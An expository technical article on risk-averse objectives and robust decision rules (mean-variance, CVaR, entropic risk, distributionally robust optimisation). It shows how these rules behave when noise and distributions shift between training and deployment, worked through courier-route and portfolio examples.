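# Risk-averse objectives and robust decision rules under distribution shift between training and deployment

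## Risk-averse objectives, robust rules and kinds of distribution shift

A risk-averse objective scores a model or a decision by the spread of its outcomes, or their bad tail, as well as their average. A robust decision rule selects the option whose worst case, over a stated set of possibilities, is least bad. Economists, statisticians and engineers developed both for choices under uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers now also use them against *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one encountered in deployment. The two approaches sometimes lead to the same choice but can lead to opposite ones, especially after a change in the noise, the random part of the outcomes that no model predicts.

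Suppose a courier firm has a log of 100 trips on each of two routes and must commit to one route for the coming year. Route A took 30 minutes on 90 trips and 70 minutes on the other 10, an average of 34. Route B took 36 minutes every time. The log is the training data, the coming year is deployment, and the loss is minutes on the road. The firm can apply any criterion to the log, but how well its choice turns out depends only on trip times in the coming year.

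### Objectives and rules

In the formulas below, $h$ is the decision or model, $Z$ is a random case, and $L=\ell(h;Z)$ is the loss of $h$ on that case. $P$ is the distribution the training data came from, approximated in practice by giving each training record equal weight. Each method minimizes the quantity in the middle column over $h$.

| Method | Quantity to minimise | Reading |
|---|---|---|
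| Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h;Z_i)$ | The average loss on the training data. |
| Mean-variance objective | $\mathbb{E}_P[L]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_P[L]$ | The average loss plus a charge for variability, at a price $\lambda$. |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | $\mathbb{E}_P[L \mid L\ge q_{1-\alpha}]$ | The average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, those beyond the quantile $q_{1-\alpha}$. |
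| Entropic risk | $\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\theta L}]$ | An average in which large losses count exponentially more. |
| Robust optimisation | $\max_{z\in U}\ell(h;z)$ | The loss at the worst parameter value in a set $U$, with no probabilities at all. |
| Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) | $\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]$ | The average loss under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{Q}$. |

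Under ERM the firm takes route A, which averages 34 minutes against 36 for route B. Under the mean-variance objective it switches to B once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/144, about 0.014, because route A's times have a variance of 144 (a standard deviation of 12 minutes) and route B's have none. (For rewards, the variance term is subtracted instead of added.) CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ is 70 minutes for A and 36 for B, so it also favours B. With entropic risk, the choice depends on $\theta$. At $\theta=0.01$ route A scores 34.8, still below B's 36, but at $\theta=0.1$ it scores 48.5 and the firm chooses B. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, note that a large $\theta$ turns entropic risk into a smooth approximation of the single largest loss. They also point out that an unusually quick trip raises the variance just as an unusually slow one does, whereas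 CVaR and entropic risk put their weight on the slow ones.

All of these objectives can be computed from the log alone. Robust optimisation and DRO also need a set that somebody has to specify. If $U$ holds only the trip times in the log, the worst cases are 70 minutes for route A and 36 for route B, so the firm takes B. But suppose route B crosses a bridge that could close, and the trip takes 90 minutes by the detour. Adding that time to $U$ raises B's worst case to 90 minutes, and the firm takes A.

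Robust optimisation gives the closed bridge full weight however unlikely it is. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives this equal treatment of all parameter values as one reason researchers moved to sets of distributions. DRO compares worst-case averages, so a closure counts in proportion to how often the firm thinks it could happen. If the firm allows for slow trips on route A to rise from 10 to 20 per cent, A's worst average is 38 minutes. Route B then remains the better choice unless the firm allows for closures on more than about 3.7 per cent of trips.

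The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the *ambiguity set*. It often contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution, and that distance is its *radius*. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) explains that DRO lies between two extremes. It reduces to ordinary minimisation of expected loss when the set contains only the true distribution, and to robust optimisation when the set contains every distribution on $U$. Another way to build the set is to take known groups in the data, such as regions or age bands, and include every mixture of them. No mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group, so this version, *group DRO*, minimises the average loss of the worst group. Risk-averse objectives and DRO also overlap more than the table suggests, because many risk measures equal a worst-case average over some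 particular set of distributions.

Harry Markowitz introduced the mean-variance criterion for choosing portfolios in 1952. The maximin rule, which is to choose the action whose worst result is best, is named after Abraham Wald, who began recasting statistics as decision-making with a loss function in 1939. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how many papers a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand should order to maximize worst-case expected profit. Peter Huber's 1964 work addressed a different problem, training data that contain a share of arbitrary contamination, and led to *robust statistics*, which limits the influence of outliers.

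### What can change after training

A prediction model maps inputs $X$, the recorded facts about a case, to an outcome $Y$. An *X-shift* changes which inputs occur, while a *Y|X-shift* changes how outcomes depend on the inputs. The two can lower a model's performance by the same amount and still require different remedies. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with models that predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000.

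One test drew 80 per cent of the training data from Californians aged 25 or under and reversed the proportions in the target data. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points, and a decomposition of the fall attributed none of it to a Y|X-shift, meaning a change in the incomes that go with similar census entries. When a second test trained on California and tested on Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and 89 per cent of that came from a Y|X-shift. Someone facing the age shift can give more weight to the older Californians already in the training data, but reweighting Californians can't supply the missing information about pay in Puerto Rico.

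Y|X-shift, the harder case, accounted for over half of the accuracy drop in 87.2 per cent of the 169 pairs of source and target populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is variables missing from the tables. They expect the pattern to be weaker for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

A *noise shift* changes the random disturbances and, unless stated otherwise, does not change average outcomes. When it affects outcomes, it is strictly speaking a Y|X-shift, because it changes the distribution of $Y$ around its average. It has a separate name because a forecast of the average can stay exactly right while the losses change greatly. The disturbances can change in scale, correlation or tails, and route A can illustrate each.

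Suppose an express lane opens. Nine trips in ten now take 26 minutes, and the tenth takes 106 because the lane jams. The average is still 34 minutes, but the standard deviation has doubled from 12 minutes to 24.

Correlation can change only when there are at least two sources of noise. Suppose the firm adds a second van on another route with the same pattern of delays. While the delays are independent, both vans run late on one day in a hundred, and their combined time has a standard deviation of 17 minutes. Roadworks then send both vans through the same junction, so they are late on the same days. Both now run late on one day in ten, and the standard deviation of their combined time rises to 24 minutes. Each van's delays still follow the same pattern as before, so the change can't be detected from either van's log alone.

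A shift can change the tail of a distribution without changing its mean or variance. Suppose 99 trips in 100 on route A now take 32.8 minutes and the other takes 153. The average is 34 minutes and the standard deviation 12, as in the original log, so the mean-variance objective gives the route the same score as before. CVaR at one tenth improves from 70 minutes to 44.9, because the worst tenth now consists of one 153-minute trip for every nine 32.8-minute trips. Entropic risk at $\theta=0.1$ worsens from 48.5 to 107. Whether the shift made the route riskier therefore depends on the risk measure.

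### Outcome risk and model uncertainty

*Outcome risk* is the randomness that remains even for someone who knows the distribution, while *model uncertainty* is ignorance of which distribution holds. Kuhn and colleagues trace the distinction in economics to John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, both in 1921, and to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. In the experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know. A variance penalty cannot express that preference, because someone who treats the unknown urn as fifty-fifty computes the same mean and variance for a one-unit bet on either urn.

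The courier firm doesn't know how likely the bridge on route B is to close, just as a bettor doesn't know the odds for the unknown urn. The logged trips on route B have zero variance, but that is almost no evidence about the bridge. Even if closures already affected one trip in a hundred, independently of one another, a log of 100 trips would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. And if repairs to the bridge began after the firm had chosen its route, no quantity of old records would have shown them. If the bridge then closed on one trip in five, route B would average 46.8 minutes with a standard deviation of 21.6. The firm would have chosen B to avoid variability, but B would be both slower and more variable than route A, which would still average 34 minutes with a standard deviation of 12.

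Robust rules address model uncertainty directly, but they protect only against the distributions in their ambiguity set. If a firm builds this set by reweighting logged trips, it leaves out any closure missing from the logs, whatever radius it picks.

### Four yardsticks

Average loss in deployment is the obvious way to score a choice. *Worst-group loss* is the average loss in whichever group fares worst. *Spread* can mean the variance of the losses in deployment or the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. *Regret under the target* compares a decision with the best one available for the deployment distribution $Q$:

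$$\mathrm{Regret}_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h;Z)]-\min_{h'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h';Z)].$$

With the bridge closed on one trip in five, route B has a regret of 12.8 minutes and route A has none. (Liu and colleagues use a relative version, which divides the two terms and subtracts one.)

These measures can rank the same models differently. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, ERM reached 95.8 per cent accuracy on average and 37.8 per cent on the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5 per cent on average and 86.7 per cent on the worst group.

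Group DRO does not always lower average accuracy. In an income-prediction experiment with a shift between training and test data, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that group DRO had an average accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for ERM, and a worst-group accuracy of 0.56, compared with 0.08. The gap between groups narrowed from more than 0.9 to 0.26. Standard DRO, though also designed for robustness, did slightly worse than ERM on both average and worst-group accuracy.

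Worst-case loss and regret can favor different choices when some distributions are noisier than others. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which the task is to guess the mean of a quantity under squared error. The only available guesses are 0.3 and 0.6. The quantity comes either from a source that always yields 0.1 or from a fair coin that yields 0 or 1.

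| Guess | Loss, steady source | Loss, coin | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6, which has the lower worst-case loss. The coin is the worst case for either guess because its noise adds 0.25 of squared error that no guess can remove. DRO therefore compares the guesses only on the coin, where 0.6 reduces the loss by 0.03, even though 0.3 would reduce the loss on the steady source by 0.21. Subtracting each source's lowest attainable loss removes the noise from the comparison, and 0.3 is then the better choice.

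Minimising the worst regret can also select a poor model, as another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Under two possible distributions, the first of three models has losses of 0 and 1, the second 0.5 and 0.9, and the third just over 0.5 and exactly 0.4. Minimising the worst regret selects the second model because its largest regret is slightly smaller than the third's, even though its loss under the second distribution is 0.5 higher. DRO selects the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

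## Which shifts a risk-averse objective protects against

Many risk-averse objectives equal the average loss under a distribution in which bad cases are more common than in the training data. Minimising such an objective therefore guards against some distribution shifts, even if no one intended it to, and the objective's formula determines which ones.

### Risk measures as reweighted averages

Let $Q$ be a distribution that might hold in deployment, and let $w$ be the factor by which it multiplies the training probability of each case. A case with $w=2$ becomes twice as common. The factors can't be negative, and they must average 1 under the training distribution $P$ for the new probabilities to add up. The average loss under $Q$ is then $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\mathbb{E}_P[wL]$, and a large family of risk measures has the form

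$$\rho(L)=\sup_{w}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[wL]-C(w)\big\},$$

where $C(w)$ is a charge for moving away from the training distribution. If the charge is zero inside some ambiguity set and infinite outside it, this is DRO. Each case pairs inputs with an outcome, so the reweighting can represent an X-shift, a Y|X-shift or a mixture of the two.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the general result to Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath in 1999 and Delbaen in 2002. Given a continuity condition, a *coherent* risk measure equals the worst-case average loss over some set of distributions, with no penalty on any distribution in the set. A risk measure is coherent if raising a loss never lowers the risk, adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk, doubling every loss doubles the risk, and the risk of a blend of two decisions never exceeds the same blend of their risks. CVaR meets all four conditions.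 Entropic risk fails the doubling condition. Mean plus standard deviation has the more serious failure, because raising a loss can lower the risk it assigns.

One example illustrates all three measures. A decision has a loss of 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so its average loss is 1 and its standard deviation is 3.

### CVaR caps the growth of every probability

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the highest average loss attainable when no case may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as in training:

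$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\sup\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[wL] : 0\le w\le 1/\alpha,\ \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1\big\}.$$

To see why, pick any threshold $\gamma$. Because the factors average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[wL]=\gamma+\mathbb{E}_P[w(L-\gamma)]\le\gamma+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max(L-\gamma,0)].$$

The inequality raises $w$ to its cap wherever the loss exceeds $\gamma$ and drops the cases below $\gamma$, which could only reduce the total. When $\gamma$ is the loss that cuts off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, setting $w$ to $1/\alpha$ above $\gamma$ and 0 below it attains the bound (cases exactly at $\gamma$ get the remaining probability). The bound then equals the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$, which is the definition of CVaR.

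In the example with $\alpha=0.2$, the cap is 5, so the bad case's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and CVaR is 5. Averaging the worst fifth of cases gives the same answer, since half of them have loss 10 and half have loss 0. At $\alpha=0.1$, the bad case's probability rises to 1 and CVaR reaches 10, where it stays for any smaller $\alpha$.

The choice of $\alpha$ affects which parts of the loss distribution the objective responds to, as well as the severity of the test. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) show that when the cap is $1+\varepsilon$, for small $\varepsilon$, the worst-case average exceeds the mean by $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the mean and the *smallest* loss. With a cap of 1.1 the example scores 1.1, and so does a decision that loses 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. A CVaR with $\alpha$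 near 1 thus barely responds to the shape of the bad tail. Gotoh and colleagues show that a weighted average of the mean and a CVaR with small $\alpha$ does respond to it, because the sensitivity of that average is the gap between the CVaR and the mean.

### Entropic risk charges for divergence

Entropic risk has no cap. It subtracts a charge proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]$, which is zero when $Q=P$ and grows as the two distributions separate:

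$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\theta L}]=\sup_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}.$$

The proof takes one substitution. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution with factors $w^*=e^{\theta L}/\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\theta L}]$. For any $Q$, the divergence splits into $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)+\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w^*]$. Writing out $\log w^*$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\theta L}]-\frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*).$$

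The last divergence is never negative and vanishes only at $Q=Q^*$, so $Q^*$ attains the maximum, and the maximum is the entropic risk.

At $\theta=0.2$, the bad case in the example has probability 0.45 under $Q^*$, and the average loss is 4.51. Subtracting the divergence penalty $\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\|P)/\theta$, which is 2.04, gives an entropic risk of about 2.47. The same identity guarantees that the average loss under any deployment distribution $Q$ exceeds the entropic risk by at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\theta$.

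Doubling both losses in the example nearly quadruples the entropic risk, from 2.47 to 9.25, because a fixed $\theta$ allows more divergence when the losses are larger. A firm that switches its units from minutes to seconds therefore has to rescale $\theta$ to keep the same attitude to risk. Replacing the penalty on divergence with a fixed limit removes this problem. The resulting measure, *entropic value-at-risk*, is coherent, and in the example a limit of 0.41 gives the full 4.51.

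### Mean plus standard deviation and the chi-square ball

The *chi-square divergence* is the average squared deviation of the factors from 1, $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$. Suppose the ambiguity set contains every distribution for which this is at most $r$. Write $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the loss in training. Since $w-1$ averages zero, subtracting the mean from $L$ changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

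$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\mu+\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(L-\mu)]\le\mu+\sqrt{r}\,\sigma.$$

The bound holds with equality only when the factors increase linearly with the loss, $w=1+\sqrt{r}\,(L-\mu)/\sigma$. At radius $r=1$, the factor is $1+9/3=4$ for the example's bad case and $1-1/3=2/3$ for its good case. The bad case's probability therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the worst-case average loss is 4, which is the mean of 1 plus one standard deviation of 3.

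The straight line can run below zero, but a distribution can't have negative factors. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) shows that the worst case equals the mean plus $\sqrt{r}$ standard deviations if and only if the smallest loss keeps a non-negative factor, that is, $\sqrt{r}\,(\mu-L_{\min})\le\sigma$. (The paper puts a half in front of the divergence, so $r=1$ here is one half there.) The example satisfies the condition up to $r=9$, where the bad case has all the probability. At $r=16$ the formula gives 13, more than any loss the decision can produce, while the true worst case stays at 10.

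The upper bound always holds, because Cauchy–Schwarz applies whatever the signs of the terms. When the condition fails, mean plus standard deviation still bounds the expected loss under every distribution in the ball, but it also covers weightings with negative probabilities, so it can overstate the worst case.

Exact computation with the factors kept non-negative leads back to something that looks like CVaR. A formula in Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, reduces for the chi-square ball to

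$$\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[\max(L-\eta,0)^2]}\Big\}.$$

As in CVaR, only losses above a threshold count, but here the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold is squared. In the example at $r=1$, the best threshold is $-2$, which is below every loss, so all cases count and the value is again 4.

The mean-variance objective has the same structure, with a penalty in place of a radius. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_P[wL]-\frac{1}{4\lambda}\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$ over factors $w$ that average 1 and may be negative gives $\mu+\lambda\sigma^2$, with the maximum at $w=1+2\lambda(L-\mu)$. In the earlier courier example, the quick trips on route A are 4 minutes under the average, so their factor is $1-8\lambda$, which is non-negative up to $\lambda=0.125$. The firm switches to route B once $\lambda$ passes 0.014. Between 0.014 and 0.125, it makes exactly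 the choice that a robust rule with a chi-square penalty would make. Above 0.125 the firm still picks B, but the factor for the quick trips is negative, so the score for route A no longer corresponds to a distribution.

### When the weights turn negative

A negative factor means that an improvement lowers the score. For example, if rewards are scored as the mean minus half the variance, a sure payment of 1 scores 1. A gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1 never pays less than the sure option. But its mean is 2 and its variance is 9, so it scores $2-4.5=-2.5$ and ranks below the sure payment.

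For rewards the factor is $1-2\lambda(R-\mu)$, so with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the payment of 1 gets a factor of 2 and the payment of 11 gets $-8$. The payment of 11 has probability 0.1, so raising it lowers the score at a rate of 0.8 per unit. The firm gives up 1 on average by taking the sure payment and gets no protection in return, since no probabilities on those two payments could make the gamble worse than the sure payment.

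Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, treat mean-variance scores as economically meaningless wherever this happens. One of their examples shows it happening with less skew. Four states are equally likely, one asset pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The first scores 1.25 under mean minus variance, and the second scores 0.56. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, state that with a penalty of $\theta/2$ times the variance, the score respects dominance among payoffs that never exceed their mean by more than $1/\theta$. In the gamble, that limit is 1 and the prize exceeds the mean by 9.

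Maccheroni and colleagues fix this by forbidding negative factors. This leaves the score unchanged inside the safe region and, outside it, is equivalent to capping the payoff before applying mean-variance. The gamble then scores 1.056 and beats the sure payment. But its top prize now has a factor of zero, so the score would still be 1.056 if the prize were 1,000. Wang and colleagues object to this indifference and require every factor to stay above a positive floor. A floor of one half raises the gamble's score to 1.51, and a larger prize raises it further. Wang and colleagues find that the optimal portfolios under the three criteria differ significantly in a single-period problem. The portfolios can coincide when trading is continuous and prices don't jump, if the floor meets a certain condition.

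Whether a variance penalty works as a robust rule therefore depends on the skew of the loss. The loss example was safe at radius 1 because its rare case was the bad one. If the probabilities are reversed, so that the loss is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the mean plus standard deviation is $9+3=12$. The penalty then ranks this decision as worse than a certain loss of 10, even though the decision never loses more than 10. The chi-square worst case with proper weights is 10.

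### Small radii and the variance expansion

Chi-square balls are one member of a family. An *f-divergence* averages some convex function of the factors, $D_f=\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]$ with $f(1)=0$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence belongs to the family too. Duchi and colleagues prove that for small radii the choice of a smooth $f$ hardly matters. With $n$ independent training records, a radius of $\rho/n$ and $f$ scaled so that $f''(1)=2$,

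$$\sup_{D_f\le\rho/n}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h;Z)]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(h;Z)]+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(h;Z)]}+\text{a remainder},$$

where $\hat P_n$ gives each record equal weight and the remainder shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The reason is that a small radius keeps every factor close to 1, where any smooth $f$ with this scaling looks like $(w-1)^2$. Under regularity conditions on the loss and a bounded set of decisions, the remainder is small for all decisions at once. Minimising the robust objective then nearly minimises the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

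In the example, the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler worst cases, in the same scaling, are close at a radius of 0.01 (1.30 and 1.31) but further apart at a radius of 1 (4.00 and 4.95). Duchi and Namkoong show that, for the chi-square ball, the robust value falls short of the mean plus $\sqrt r$ standard deviations by at most $r$ times the range of the loss.

Smoothness is essential here. Gotoh and colleagues show that an ambiguity set defined by total variation, the sum of absolute changes in probability, penalises half the *range* of the losses. The cap behind CVaR isn't smooth either, which is why CVaR behaved differently at small radii above. Gotoh and colleagues also warn that reducing a decision's sensitivity to errors in one tail can leave it more exposed to errors in the other.

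The robust form has a computational advantage. The variance of a loss is generally not convex in the decision, even when the loss is. In an example from Duchi and Namkoong, the target is equally likely to be $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 or 2, and the standard deviation of a guess's absolute error has several local minima. The worst-case average over a fixed set of distributions is convex whenever the loss is, so standard solvers can find its minimum.

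Portfolios are the exception, because returns are linear in the holdings and the penalised objective is already convex. Duchi and colleagues use them to compare the two approaches directly. If $x$ is the vector of holdings and $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ are the sample mean and covariance of returns, the worst-case expected return over a small ball is approximately

$$\mu_n^\top x-\sqrt{\tfrac{\rho}{n}\,x^\top\Sigma_n x},$$

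which is Markowitz's trade-off between return and spread. They call the remaining differences minor: Markowitz's objective penalises upward as well as downward deviations, whereas the robust one penalises only the downside and is coherent. More exactly, the robust rule may reduce the weight on a high return to zero but never below it. For returns with rare large gains, as in the gamble above, the difference isn't minor once the radius is large enough for the condition to fail.

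The expansion concerns the error from having only $n$ records. Duchi and colleagues assume that the training data come from the deployment distribution, and they choose the radius to cover that error. For 95 per cent confidence, $\rho$ is 3.84. If the bad case makes up 10 per cent of the records, as in the example, that covers a rise in its probability from 0.10 to about 0.16 with 100 records, but only to 0.106 with 10,000. A change in deployment conditions doesn't get smaller with more records, so the radius has to be set on other grounds to protect against it.

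Weighting large losses heavily is also harmful when some of those losses are recording errors. Holland (2023), in *Robust variance-regularized risk minimization with concomitant scaling*, notes that the robust surrogate is at least as sensitive to outliers as the sample mean and standard deviation it replaces.

### Losses that reweighting cannot reach

Reweighting the courier firm's log cannot add the missing bridge closure, because an event with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever factor multiplies it. Every CVaR set, Kullback–Leibler ball and chi-square ball around the training data also only reweights recorded cases, so no worst-case average over these sets can exceed the largest recorded loss. Noise shifts reach this limit quickly, because larger disturbances tend to produce unrecorded losses.

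If a forecast always misses by exactly one unit, half the time too high and half the time too low, its squared error is always 1. The variance of the loss is zero, and CVaR, entropic risk and every chi-square worst case equal 1 at any setting. If the noise then doubles in scale, the forecast is still right on average, but every loss rises to 4, an increase that could not be predicted from any of these measures.

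Real errors vary more than that, so reweighting the log can match some increases in noise. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the largest squared error in a log of 100 is typically about 7.3. Some reweighting of the log can then match the average squared error of 4 that results from doubling the standard deviation, but usually none can match the 9 that results from tripling it.

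Simulations by Duchi and colleagues suggest that heavy-tailed problems can require a lot of data. They reweighted samples to build nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals for the optimal value of a CVaR problem. With 20 normally distributed records, the intervals contained the true value in 92 per cent of runs. In one heavy-tailed version, they contained it in 29 per cent of runs with 20 records, 67 per cent with 10,000, and 94 per cent with 100,000. Much of the shortfall probably arises because small samples seldom include the losses that dominate such a tail, and reweighting cannot add them. Intervals from the usual normal approximation, whose endpoints needn't be reweighted averages, contained the true value in every run with 20 heavy-tailed records.

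More data wouldn't remove every obstacle. Suppose the firm knew the normal distribution of its errors exactly, so every error size was possible. If the standard deviation grows from 1 to $s$, very large errors become many times more common, and the factor $w$ grows without limit in the tail. Even a slight increase therefore breaks the cap in CVaR for every $\alpha$. The chi-square divergence is $1/(s\sqrt{2-s^2})-1$, which is finite only while the variance less than doubles. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is $(s^2-1)/2-\log s$, which is finite for every $s$.

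Entropic risk fits this case unusually well. With squared-error loss and normal errors of standard deviation 1, its worst-case distribution $Q^*$ is also normal, with variance $1/(1-2\theta)$. At $\theta=3/8$ the variance is 4, so the standard deviation doubles. The risk is infinite when $\theta \ge 1/2$.

*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that balls defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence or by polynomial divergences are inadequate for moderately heavy-tailed reference models, such as the lognormal. These balls either give infinitely pessimistic worst cases or exclude power-law tails, in which extreme events are far more common. The paper proposes new divergences with intermediate pessimism. The journal version, *The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models* (2019), adds that no single divergence is appropriate for every reference model. Anyone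 worried about fatter tails therefore has to choose a divergence that suits the training distribution.

For any shift, one can calculate the smallest set of each kind that contains it. In the rows on normal noise, the training distribution is assumed to be known exactly. The other rows use the courier firm's logs, with the frequencies in the example as the training probabilities.

| Shift | CVaR | Kullback–Leibler ball | Chi-square ball |
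|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trips on route A rise from 10 to 20 per cent | $\alpha\le 0.5$ | radius 0.04 | radius 0.11 |
| Two vans' independent delays come to coincide | $\alpha\le 0.1$ | radius 0.33 | radius 1 |
| Normal noise grows by 20 per cent in scale | none | radius 0.04 | radius 0.11 |
| Normal noise doubles in scale | none | radius 0.81 | none |
| Trips of 153 minutes appear, where the log stops at 70 | none | none | none |

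A risk-averse objective can still protect a decision against a shift outside the set, because the worst-case average may be at least as high as the average loss after the shift. With the normal errors above, CVaR at $\alpha=1/8$ is 4.02, just over the average squared error of 4 that would result if the noise doubled in scale. But to choose $\alpha$ this way, the firm would have to know in advance how much larger the noise could get. If the noise tripled in scale, the average squared error would be 9, well above 4.02.

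Reweighting handles the change in correlation better than any other noise shift, because the change involves no new trip times, only more days when both vans run late. The change doesn't matter if the firm cares only about average total minutes, but it does if a delivery fails when both vans are late. To reweight for it, the firm needs a log that records both vans on the same days and includes at least one day when both were late.

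## Mean-variance decisions when the noise changes

A mean-variance investor uses the variance of past returns to size each holding. If returns later become more variable, the holding is too large, even when the forecast of the average return was right. In simple cases, a few lines of algebra give the resulting loss. With real portfolios, investors also have to estimate averages and variances from limited data, so a backtest shows the combined effect of poor estimates and changed conditions.

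### One risky holding

Suppose an investor divides money between a share index and cash that pays no interest. The index has an average annual return $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the investor holds $x$ times their wealth in it. The mean-variance score is

$$S(x)=x\mu-\frac{\gamma}{2}x^2\sigma^2,$$

where $\gamma/2$ is the price of variance, written $\lambda$ earlier. The slope, $\mu-\gamma x\sigma^2$, is zero at

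$$x^*=\frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2},\qquad\text{where the score is}\qquad V=\frac{\mu^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

With an average return of 8 per cent, a standard deviation of 20 per cent and $\gamma=2$, the investor puts all their wealth in the index. Subtracting a variance penalty of 4 percentage points from the average return gives $V=4$ per cent. This is also the *certainty equivalent*, the sure return the investor would value as highly as the risky holding.

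Now suppose that the variance in deployment is $k$ times larger and the average return is the same. In training, the score was a reward of $2V$ less a charge of $V$. The reward stays at $2V$ and the charge grows to $kV$, so

$$S_k(x^*)=V(2-k).$$

The score reaches zero at $k=2$, when the standard deviation has grown from 20 to about 28 per cent, and the investor would have done equally well in cash. At $k=4$, when the standard deviation is 40 per cent, the score is $-2V$, or minus 8 per cent.

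A robust investor might allow for any variance up to $4\sigma^2$. More variance lowers the score of every holding, so the worst case is always $4\sigma^2$, and the best holding against it is $x^*/4$. When the variance is $k\sigma^2$, this holding has a reward of $V/2$ and a charge of $kV/16$. Its score is $0.44V$ if the variance stays at $\sigma^2$ and $0.25V$ if it rises to $4\sigma^2$.

| Standard deviation in deployment | $k$ | Score of the full holding | Score of the quarter holding | Best score attainable |
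|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4.00% | 1.75% | 4.00% |
| 25.3% | 1.6 | 1.60% | 1.60% | 2.50% |
| 28.3% | 2 | 0.00% | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| 40% | 4 | −8.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The quarter holding does better than the ordinary one once the variance has grown by more than 60 per cent. More generally, a holding chosen for variance up to $m\sigma^2$ does better than the ordinary one once $k$ exceeds $2m/(m+1)$, which is below 2 for every $m$. Even an investor who holds only cash does better than the ordinary investor once the variance has more than doubled.

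The robust holding scores 2.25 points less than the holding that is optimal for variance $\sigma^2$ when nothing changes, and 9 points more when the variance quadruples. If those are the only two possibilities, the robust holding has the higher average score when the chance of quadrupling exceeds one in five. But an investor who knew that the chance was one in five wouldn't need to plan for the worst case. The average variance would be $1.6\sigma^2$, and a holding of 62.5 per cent would score 2.5 per cent on average, against 1.6 per cent for either of the other two. The robust holding is for investors who can put a limit on the variance but don't know how likely it is to change.

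None of this shows up in average returns. The full holding averages 8 per cent in every row of the table, and the quarter holding averages 2 per cent. Someone judging by average return alone would see no failure by the first investor and would think the second had needlessly given up three quarters of the gain.

The noise shift therefore did harm only if the investor has a reason to mind variance, such as reinvestment. Wealth that is fully reinvested compounds at roughly the average return minus half the variance. At a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the full holding compounds at about 6 per cent a year. At 40 per cent, its growth falls to about zero, while the quarter holding still compounds at about 1.5 per cent.

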